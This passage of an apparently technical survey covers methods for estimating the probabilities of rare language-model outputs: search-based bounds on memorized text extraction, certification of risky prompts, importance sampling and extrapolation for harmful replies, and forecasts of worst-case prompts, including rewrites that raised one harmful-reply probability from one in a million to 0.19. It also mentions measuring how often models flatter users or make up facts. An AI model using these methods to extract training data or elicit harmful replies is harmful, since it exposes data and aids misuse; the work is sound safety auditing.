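5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are 50 tokens long, but keep all of the up to 800 candidates at the last step.
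6. Select the candidates within five edits of the real continuation and add up their probabilities.

The sum of the candidates' probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of a near-verbatim copy, because the candidates are all different and each probability is exact under the decoding settings. Llama 1 13B reproduces the *Gatsby* passage word for word with probability 0.1431, while the lower bound for a near-verbatim copy is 0.716. The three most obvious variants together contribute only half of that bound.

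Beam search works well here because few tokens in a memorized text differ from the model's first choice. A token that is not the first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten such tokens would bring the text's probability below the extraction threshold of 0.001. A text that reaches the threshold can therefore contain at most nine of them.

A search that keeps the 20 most probable partial outputs at each step never drops an output with a probability of at least 0.05, because each of its beginnings is at least as probable and no more than 20 sequences of the same length can have a probability that high. A less probable output can be dropped if 20 other partial outputs are more probable at any step, even if it would later have become more probable than them.

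The search extends 20 partial outputs by 50 tokens each, so it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. On the *Gatsby* passage that Cooper and colleagues had sampled from Llama 2 7B, the search recovered 89.4% of the average Monte Carlo estimate from runs of 10,000 samples, whereas 20 samples would most likely have included no copy. The Monte Carlo estimate came from three runs, with about 300 hits in total, and has a relative error of about 6%, so the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to 100%. One passage is also too little to show how well the method works in general.

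Cooper and colleagues obtained the near-verbatim rate of 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B by applying this method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. They counted a passage as extractable by search if its lower bound was at least 0.001.

| Method | Exact copies | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, probability at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing a few edits raised the rate more than switching from greedy decoding to probabilities did, and doing both raised it more than fourfold. The search can miss copies, so its rates are lower bounds too. On 5,000 passages written after the model's training cutoff, the rates stayed close to zero, which suggests that predictable text explains little of the increase.

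Exact scoring can miss a memorized passage. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the threshold for Llama 2 70B only when near-verbatim copies were counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero under top-k sampling. The copies typically differed in spelling or in the spacing around a dash. One such passage had a near-verbatim probability of 0.777 with a single edit. The number of passages that reached the threshold only through near-verbatim copies rose from 76 for the 7B model to 1,606 for the 70B model, so exact scoring understated how much memorization grew with model size.

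A refined version of the search also drops any partial output that can no longer come within five edits of the target. This leaves more room for possible copies, and often lets the search stop early when none remain. This version also gives an upper bound if the program adds up the probability of the viable outputs it dropped for lack of space. Cooper and colleagues found that this bound was often too loose to be useful. A low result from their method is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized a passage.

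### Searching for rare outputs

A program that follows the most probable outputs may never reach a rare one, so Nazeri and colleagues direct the search toward harmful outputs. Their method compares the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies. It then expands the partial outputs that have both a high probability and activations similar to those for the harmful replies. When the grader flags a partial output, the program adds its probability to the lower bound and stops expanding it. This requires a grader that would also flag every continuation of a flagged output.

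The activations only determine where to search. If they are a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid because it sums the exact probabilities of only outputs the grader has flagged.

In the four experiments where Nazeri and colleagues sampled 1,000 tokens and found no harmful replies, a search with the same budget gave a lower bound above zero in nearly every setting, but the largest was only 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The corresponding upper limit from sampling was 0.10, about 75,000 times higher. The search proved that harmful replies were possible but did not show whether they were extremely rare or fairly common.

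A lower bound found by search is a poor way to compare settings. For one prompt, the bound fell from 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at temperature 0.4 to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at temperature 1. Without an upper bound, we can't tell whether the true probability fell or the search found a smaller part of it.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared this method with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. Both methods had the same budget of forward passes per prompt, but the one-sided search went somewhat over it.

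| Task | Model | Risky with BEAVER | Risky with the one-sided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Qwen3 4B | 19 | 12 |
| Insecure code | Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 13 |
| Toxic text | Qwen3 4B | 8 | 6 |
| Toxic text | Gemma 3 12B | 47 | 20 |

The one-sided search cannot certify any prompt as safe, and it left 30 to 44 of the 50 prompts undecided, compared with 3 to 21 for BEAVER. But Wadhwa and colleagues used their own implementation of the one-sided search, and a threshold of 10% favours a search that starts with the most probable outputs. Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for events thousands of times rarer, so a fair test would also compare the two methods on such events.

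### Sampling what the search leaves open

Search and sampling can also be combined on one prompt. The search computes the probabilities of the probable outputs exactly, and sampling estimates how much of the remaining probability belongs to the event. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, developed hybrids of beam search and importance sampling to estimate, for example, the probability that one event will occur before another. They tested their methods on four datasets of event sequences and on GPT-2.

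In the simplest version, the analyst picks an unresolved leaf at random in proportion to its probability, lets the model finish the output, and grades it. If $\hat q$ is the share of $m$ such outputs that belong to the event, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat P = P_L + U\hat q, \qquad \text{standard error} = U\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}$$

where $q$ is the true share. In the shell-command example, $P_L$ is 0.58 and $U$ is 0.33. If half of the unresolved mass satisfies the requirement, the event probability is 0.745. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.017, compared with 0.044 for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 700 draws to match that.

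The estimate is no longer certain, but it always lies within the deterministic bounds. The gain is smaller for a rare event. If a search leaves 15% of the probability unresolved and every violation lies in that part, a draw from that part is only about seven times as likely to be a violation as an ordinary sample.

### When the bounds are wide or wrong

Long and varied outputs are the hardest case for a search. If a model writes 32 tokens and chooses between two equally likely tokens at every position, each partial output has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, just under 0.001, after ten tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would use 1,023 forward passes and stop before finishing any output, with the bounds still at 0 and 1. The same number of passes could generate about 32 complete samples, enough to estimate the probability of any event with a standard error of at most 9 percentage points.

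Real replies can behave like this even when they all mean the same thing. When Wadhwa and colleagues bounded the probability of reasoning models' final answers, they could rarely certify refusals as safe. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and each version fell below the tolerance, so most of these cases stayed undecided.

Limiting the length makes the search practical but changes the event whose probability is bounded. BEAVER treats a reply that reaches 32 tokens as finished, so it does not count violations after that point. A prompt certified as safe is therefore certified only for the first 32 tokens of the reply, and many chatbots write replies of several hundred tokens.

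Every mistake the grader makes also carries over into the bounds. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the score at which their classifier labels a text toxic. As they raised this cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 243 to 201. Each count is correct for its cut-off, but an auditor can't tell from the counts which cut-off matches human judgment.

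A search for flagged outputs is especially likely to find false positives. In three of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used a grader that flags any output containing a word from a list. Some of the flagged replies combined such a word with warnings or general remarks, and a person might not call all of them harmful. As with sampling, people can reread the flagged outputs, but after a search they can also subtract the exact probability of any false positives.

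The bounds are only as exact as the logprobs used to compute them. Wadhwa and colleagues ran the same search twice and found that 3 to 6 of 300 prompts changed category, because the server returned slightly different logprobs each time. A prompt with a bound close to the 10% threshold can be classified as risky in one run and undecided in the next, even though the model has not changed.

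## Using exact likelihoods to make sampling reach rare outputs

Search and plain sampling are impractical for an event with a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling can reach such an event if another model produces it often. The auditor samples outputs from that model, called the proposal model, and uses exact scoring to correct for the difference between it and the target model, which is the model being audited.

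### Reweighting draws from another model

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of an output under the target model and $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal, both for the same prompt. Multiplying and dividing each term of the event probability by $q(y)$ changes nothing:

$$P = \sum_{y \in A} p(y) = \sum_{y \in A} q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The last sum is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal, in which an output in the event counts as $p(y)/q(y)$ and any other output counts as 0. The ratio $w(y) = p(y)/q(y)$ is the importance weight. To estimate $P$, the auditor takes these steps:

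1. Draw $M$ outputs from the proposal model and keep their tokens.
2. Grade each output.
3. Score every hit under both models with the chain rule.
4. Subtract the proposal's logprob from the target's, and raise *e* to the power of the difference to get the weight.
5. Add up the weights of the hits and divide by $M$, the number of all draws.

The small yes-or-no model shows why this works. It outputs "No" with probability 0.08 and "Well no" with probability 0.01. Suppose a proposal outputs them with probabilities 0.40 and 0.10. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.1, so the average contribution of a draw is 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.09. This equals the model's probability of answering no, 0.08 + 0.01.

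Angell and colleagues state that, for the estimate to be right on average, the proposal must give some probability to every output the target can produce. For a single event, this only has to hold for the outputs in the event. Sampling the proposal with top-k or top-p can break this condition, because the cut-off may remove outputs that the target allows.

The best possible proposal would produce only outputs in the event, in the same proportions as the target model does. Every weight would then equal $P$, so one draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $P$, but a practical proposal can aim to hit the event often, with nearly equal weights.

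For example, take an event with a probability of 0.0001 and a budget of 500 draws. Plain sampling sees nothing 95% of the time. Now suppose a proposal produces the event with probability 0.2 and keeps the outputs within it in the right proportions. The auditor can expect 100 hits, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Only the number of hits is random, and the relative error is

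$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.2}{500 \times 0.2}} \approx 9\%$$

Plain sampling would need 1.25 million draws for the same precision.

### A form of the event that the proposal misses

The calculation changes if the event has two forms, such as two kinds of harmful reply, and the proposal produces only one of them often. In this version of the example, the target model is equally likely to produce either.

| Form of the event | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Expected hits in 500 draws |
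|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 | 100 |
| Second | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 50 | 0.0005 |

In 1,999 experiments out of 2,000, the second form never appears. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.000041 to 0.000059. The auditor gets no warning, since there are about 100 hits, all with the same weight. In the remaining experiment, a single draw with a weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high, and the method is right on average only because of these rare jumps.

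Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that it can make the estimator collapse even when the proposal produces the event far more often than the target does. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, likewise writes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

A partial remedy is to mix the two models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a mixture can serve as the proposal, an approach known as umbrella sampling. If the auditor draws half of the outputs from the target model, no weight can exceed 2, because the mixture gives every output at least half its original probability. This rules out the estimate of 0.1. But the second form would still appear in only about 1.3% of experiments, so the usual estimate would be half the true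 value. The auditor is more likely to find a missing form by comparing several proposals that fail in different ways.

### Uneven weights over long outputs

The weight of an output is the product of its token ratios:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Yang and colleagues point out that modest differences at individual tokens can build up over a long output. Suppose the target's probability for each drawn token is either 10% higher or 10% lower than the proposal's, with equal chance. The weight has mean 1 at any length, but its variance after $T$ tokens is $1.01^T - 1$. The lecture slides *Monte Carlo methods* derive the same kind of exponential growth for normal distributions as the number of dimensions increases.

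The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of draws. It is based on the ratio of the variance of plain sampling to that of importance sampling (Elvira, 2018). The course notes *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* give the approximation $M / (1 + \mathrm{Var}(w))$. The table applies this approximation to the example.

| Length of output | Variance of the weights | Effective sample size of 1,000 draws |
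|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.7 | 370 |
| 500 tokens | 144 | 7 |
| 1,000 tokens | about 21,000 | 0.05 |

At 1,000 tokens, the median weight is about 0.007, although the mean is 1. The very large weights of a few outputs make up most of the total, but an auditor will rarely draw those outputs, so a typical estimate is too low.

These figures cover all outputs. For a rare event, only the weights of the hits matter, and a proposal can be excellent if those are similar, whatever the others are. The auditor can therefore compute the effective number of hits:

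$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The estimated relative error is then $\sqrt{1/n_{\text{eff}} - 1/M}$. With 100 equal weights from 500 draws, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 100 and the relative error is 9%, as found above. If one of the 100 weights is a hundred times as large as each of the others, $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls to about 4 and the relative error rises to about 50%.

Some analysts divide the sum of the hits' weights by the sum of all weights instead of by $M$. Rebeschini shows in a lecture that when one weight dominates, this normalized estimate is practically the value of that one draw, which for an event probability is either 0 or 1. Dividing by $M$ is safer for language models, since the chain rule gives both probabilities exactly and the weights don't need normalizing.

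A low effective sample size shows that an estimate is unreliable. An estimate can also be unreliable when the effective sample size is high, because the formula uses only the outputs that the auditor has drawn. In the example with two forms, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 100 even though the estimate misses half of the event.

### Harmful replies from safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests and five models from their repeated-sampling test. For each target model, they used as the proposal a variant that often gave harmful replies. They drew 1,000 replies per request from the variant, reweighted them, and compared the result with 10,000 replies from the target model.

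They tested a range of variants on 10% of the requests and chose one for each target model. A variant that gives more harmful replies produces more hits, but it also differs more from the target, which makes the weights less even. For every target model, the chosen variant had the lowest error of those they compared.

To keep the proposal close to the target, the software could mix part of the target's distribution into the proposal at every token, and could also switch to sampling from the target model after a set number of tokens. After the switch, both distributions are the same, so the token ratios are 1 and the weight stops changing. Mixing at every token protects less against large weights than mixing whole outputs does. With equal shares, each token ratio is at most 2, but the weight could still reach 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 tokens.

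The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer draws. Angell and colleagues report that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. They also used 20 leading questions per behaviour to measure how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rare.

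The evidence is weakest for the rarest replies because their reference values are uncertain. At a probability of 0.0001, 10,000 plain samples contain one hit on average and none 37% of the time. Even at 0.001, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise, and they left out requests with no hits among the plain samples. A request with a true probability of 0.00001 could therefore enter the comparison only if it got a hit by chance, which would raise its reference value to at least 0.0001.

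A gain of 10 to 20 times is also far below the 2,500 times in the ideal example, probably because the real importance weights were uneven. It still cuts a run from 10,000 replies per request to 500 or 1,000. But building the variant requires the target model's parameters, so outside auditors usually can't apply the method to a closed model. The tests covered single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

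Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on rarer events, for which they had independent reference probabilities. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, and more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Some of these events were the presence of certain tokens in the output. Their software searches for a variant of the model in which the event is common, and keeps the variant closer to the original model when the effective sample size drops. It can start without any examples of the event, which is a great advantage at 10⁻⁹ because plain sampling would take about a billion draws to find one.

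For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the work of building the variant. The estimates were still imprecise. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, with 128 draws from GPT-2 per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates fell within an error bound that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. Such an estimate can distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not reliably from one in a hundred million. A harmful reply can take many more forms than a sentence that contains a given token, so under-coverage may be a greater problem in safety tests.

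### Estimates without a proposal or weights

An auditor can also reach rare events by sampling only from the target model and choosing which partial replies to continue. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a method from physics. The software generates many replies in parallel and pauses at fixed points to group the partial replies by how likely they seem to lead to the event, using signals from inside the model. It then copies replies in promising groups and drops some from the others.

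Suppose there are eight partial replies, each with a weight of 1/8, and only one looks promising. The software can make four copies of it with a weight of 1/32 each, and keep four of the other seven with a weight of 7/32 each. The four copies still have a total weight of 1/8, but the model now continues each one separately. Each continuation that ends in the event adds 1/32 to the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the software forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. The finished replies also remain useful if the auditor changes the definition of the event, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may rarely produce the new event. In their experiments on safety tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. But a form of the event that gives no early signal will get few copies, so a typical run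 can miss it with this method too.

A related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how the method raises a score threshold in stages and estimates the chance of passing each stage, given that the sample passed the one before. If there are six stages and each has a 0.1 chance of being passed, the event has a probability of one in a million. The method needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the event, which a yes-or-no grader does not provide.

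Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, uses a variant in which the behaviour is common, but replaces the importance weights with a trend line. At each token, the software mixes the logits of the two models:

$$z_\lambda = \lambda\, z_{\text{target}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{variant}}$$

The mixture is the variant at λ = 0 and the target model at λ = 1. The auditor measures the event rate at several values of λ where hits are still common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to λ = 1. For example, if the rate is 0.1 at λ = 0.4 and 0.01 at λ = 0.6, it falls tenfold with every step of 0.2, so the estimate for the target model is 0.0001.

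The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to separate requests that got at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts from those that got none. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling. The test measures ranking, so multiplying all of a method's estimates by ten would not change its score. The importance sampling in the comparison also sampled directly from the variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

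The straight line is an observed pattern, and the developers warn that it may not hold in other settings. The variant may also fail differently from the target model. Suppose the target produces one form of the event with probability 0.000001, and another, which the variant almost never produces, with probability 0.00001. The trend follows the form that both models share, so the estimate will be about 0.000001, when the true total is 0.000011. Importance sampling can also miss the second form in practice, but its estimate approaches the true value as the number of draws grows, while more samples for the trend line only make the wrong estimate more precise.

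### Random outputs and random prompts

Two different models can both have a 0.0001 probability of giving a bad reply. One gives a bad reply to any prompt once in 10,000 attempts, while the other always gives a bad reply to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest. Repeating the same prompt will eventually produce a bad reply from the first model, but usually not from the second. An auditor therefore has to say whether the prompt is fixed or random.

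| Study | Prompt | Output | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Fixed | Random | Probability of a harmful reply to this prompt |
| Wu and Hilton | Random | Most likely token | Share of prompts that lead to a given token |
| Jones and colleagues | Random | Scored exactly in most tests | Highest probability among many prompts |

In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) put all the randomness in the prompt. They defined eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words, in which each token is drawn independently. They estimated the probability that a given token would have the highest logit after the prompt. To get reference values, they ran three small models on more than four billion prompts of each kind, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could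 run the model only about 65,000 times per token, which is too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

For importance sampling, they drew prompts from a distribution that favoured the target token and weighted each prompt by its original probability divided by its new one. They compared this with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or logits and uses it to predict rare results. In the best version of activation extrapolation, they split each vector of internal values into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones.

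Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method with artificial pairs. A simpler form of extrapolation was barely better than always guessing the same constant. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which an auditor of an unknown event could not do. They also limited the study to a single output token and deterministic decoding, so the results are weak evidence about long harmful replies.

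Wu and Hilton think extrapolation could still be useful because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Jones and colleagues asked how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than its developers could test. Their method starts from the event probability $P(x)$ of each test prompt $x$:

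1. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P(x))$.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line to these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in use.
5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line holds, it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000.

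For most of their tests on misuse, Jones and colleagues scored a fixed harmful answer, using 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

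The highest probability is not the only risk. If a model receives prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and gives one reply to each, the chance of at least one bad reply is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - P(x_i)\bigr)$$

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a rare output, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. When Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

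A smaller experiment used repeated sampling and a keyword check instead of a fixed answer. It sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, and the highest probabilities again often followed a straight line. Forecasts of whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 0.5 were right 75% of the time. This is encouraging, but a keyword is only a rough sign that a reply is useful to an attacker.

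The method assumes that prompts in deployment will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption. A forecast based on ten prompts can also change a lot with the choice of test set. In the study's worst-case test, the largest deployment had only 90,000 prompts, so a forecast for billions of prompts would extend the line far beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

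Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply instead of the probability of a fixed answer. They had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, with the same meaning and no attempt to trick the target. The estimates for different versions of a request often varied by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite. The highest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, but plain sampling on the versions with the highest estimates did produce harmful replies in fewer attempts. Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 versions also predicted the worst cases among the rest well.

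### Replacing a random step with its exact expectation

Exact probabilities can reduce sampling error even without a proposal model. An analyst who can compute the average result of a random step can use that average instead of sampling the step. This technique is called Rao-Blackwellization.

Suppose a model writes an explanation and then answers yes or no. The probability of "no" is 0.02 after half of its explanations and 0.10 after the other half, so the overall probability of "no" is 0.06. Counting sampled answers gives a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564 per draw. The analyst can instead sample only the explanation, compute the exact probability of "no" after it, and average these probabilities across draws. Each one is either 0.02 or 0.10, so their variance is 0.0016, and the same precision takes about 35 times fewer draws.

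If $T$ stands for the text before the last step, the variance of the count splits into two parts:

$$P(1-P) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(A \mid T)\,(1 - P(A \mid T))\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(P(A \mid T)\bigr)$$

Rao-Blackwellization removes the first part, which comes from the random last step, but not the second, which comes from the earlier text. If "no" had a probability of 0.0001 after every explanation, one sampled explanation would be enough to measure it exactly. But if each explanation already determines the answer, the first part is zero and the technique doesn't help. It is also hard to apply to an event such as "the reply is harmful", which depends on hundreds of tokens rather than a single next-token distribution.

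Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, applied the technique to a common measure of how far one model differs from another. For a model $q$ that supplies the samples and a reference model $p$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The usual estimate of the KL divergence samples outputs from $q$ and averages the difference between the two models' logprobs. It can be negative, although the true value never is. Amini and colleagues also sample outputs, but they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and add these up. They prove that this estimate is right on average, never negative, and never higher in variance than the usual one. It takes little extra computation because the models have already computed the probabilities of all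 tokens.

They compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each.

| Samples per prompt in one estimate | Usual estimate | Rao-Blackwellized estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.11 |
| 5 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| 10 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one sample per prompt, the technique cut the standard deviation by about a third, which would otherwise require doubling the number of samples. It also helped in training, where developers use the KL divergence to keep a model close to its original version. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimate, and of the models with the best balance between reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimate.

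Another popular estimate did much worse, giving 6.28 ± 2.54 with one sample per prompt. It adds $w - 1$ to each logprob difference, where $w$ is the importance weight $p(y)/q(y)$. The weight averages 1 in theory, so the addition should not change the average estimate. In practice, a few outputs had enormous weights, and Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in calculating the weights.

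An auditor can also use the KL divergence to spot a poor proposal, because it is the average of $-\ln w$ over the proposal's outputs. If the retrained GPT-2 served as a proposal for the original, a divergence of 6.76 would mean that the geometric mean of the weights is about 0.001. Their ordinary mean must be 1, so rare outputs with very large weights would have to raise the mean to that value.

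## Measuring an answer that comes inside or after other text

In the small yes-or-no model, the first token of the reply nearly always gives the answer. A real chatbot may open with "Sure!", repeat the question, refuse, or write pages of reasoning first. The probabilities at the first position can then be a poor guide to the answer, even if they are exact.

### Reading the option letters

Reading an answer from the logprobs of the option tokens is a shortcut that takes one forward pass. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied it to 43 models in three steps:

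1. Write a prompt with the question and its options, labelled "A", "B" and so on, and end it with "Answer:".
2. Run the model once and read the next-token probability of each option letter.
3. Divide these probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The last step discards every reply that starts in any other way. Let $c$ be the total probability of the option tokens at the first position, $r$ the renormalized probability of one option, and $q$ the share of all other replies that end up giving that option. If a reply that starts with an option token always means that option, the event probability is

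$$P = c\,r + (1-c)\,q$$

The shortcut gives $r$, which differs from $P$ by $(1-c)(q-r)$. For "no" in the small model, $c$ is 0.98, $r$ is 0.0816 and $q$ is 0.5, so the shortcut is about 0.008 below the true value of 0.09.

With a talkative model, the error can reverse the result. Suppose a chatbot's replies to a question with two options begin as follows:

| First token | Probability | What the reply goes on to say |
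|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.03 | option A |
| "B" | 0.01 | option B |
| "Sure" | 0.80 | option A in 20% of cases, option B in 80% |
| "I" | 0.16 | a refusal |

The shortcut gives option A a probability of 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. The model chooses A in only 19% of replies, chooses B in 65%, and refuses in 16%. The 0.75 is the correct probability of A given that the reply starts with an option letter, but only 4% of replies do. The first-position probabilities alone show only that the overall probability of A is between 0.03 and 0.99. Reporting $c$ next to the renormalized values would warn readers of the problem and require no extra computation.

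Missing logprobs add another error. OpenAI's API gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues only the five most probable tokens. If an option was not among them, they assigned it the lowest listed probability or the total left over, whichever was smaller. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.04, "B" is not listed, the lowest listed probability is 0.01, and 0.02 is left over. "B" is then assigned 0.01, and renormalizing over the two options gives "A" a probability of 0.80. But the true probability of "B" could be anything from 0 to 0.01, so the renormalized probability of "A" could be as high as 1.

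The answer letters also affect the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 25 questions from a US census survey and changed which answer had which letter. All the models tended to choose "A" whatever it stood for, especially models with a few billion parameters or fewer. They note that GPT-2 could seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population, depending on the order of the options in the question about a person's sex. When they averaged over the possible orders, the answers of models without chat training were close to uniform.

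Sampling the first token under the same prompt would show the same preference for "A", so the preference is not a scoring error. But a result from one order of options applies only to that prompt. An analyst who wants to measure the model's tendency to choose a certain answer has to average over several orders.

### When the written answer differs

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the shortcut gives a different option from the written reply. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 opinion-survey questions and on MMLU, a large test of school and university subjects. Each question appeared ten times with its options in different orders. The models generated their replies with greedy decoding, and a classifier identified the option chosen in each reply. On the survey replies, its labels matched human labels 99% of the time.

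The mismatch rate on the survey questions was 66.2% for Llama 2 7B and fell to 13.3% for the 70B model. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the results were:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
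| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Comparing only average accuracy can miss many disagreements between the two methods. For Mistral 7B v0.1, their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, but they choose different answers to about one question in seven.

With greedy decoding, a reply that starts with an option letter starts with the most probable one, so it will almost always agree with the shortcut. The mismatches must therefore come mainly from replies that start with something else. On the survey questions, many of these were refusals, with Llama 2 7B declining to answer up to 51.4% of the time. It also refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" category, though the shortcut still produced an answer to each. But many other mismatches did not involve refusals.

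Stricter instructions helped only partly. Asking the model to start its answer with a single letter lowered the mismatch rate for most models, but adding a correctly formatted example that ended with "Answer: C" raised it for five of the six. With this example, the shortcut gave "C" about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. An instruction that makes the first token easier to read can also change the answer, so both measurements have to use the same prompt.

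All six models date from 2023, so their mismatch rates are weak evidence about current models. But the rates vary widely between models, and some are too high to ignore.

Sometimes the answer comes a few tokens into the response. A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Llama 2 always started with a space token and Gemma 7B usually started with "Answer:". The mismatch rate between Gemma's first-token and written answers was 56.8%, and its MMLU accuracy was 30.2% by the first token and 50.8% by the written answer. Using Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third made the results slightly more stable when the questions changed, but still less stable than the written answers.

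The analyst can also start the reply with a fixed opening such as "My answer is" and read the probabilities for the next token. This makes the next token much more likely to be an answer, but the result is again conditional on the opening. In the small model, "no" has a probability of 0.08 as the first token and 0.5 after "Well". Both values are exact, but the overall probability of "no" is 0.09. To find the overall probability, the analyst has to add up the results for all the openings the model uses, weighted by how often it uses each one, or estimate it by sampling complete replies and grading them.

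### Comparing methods on surveys

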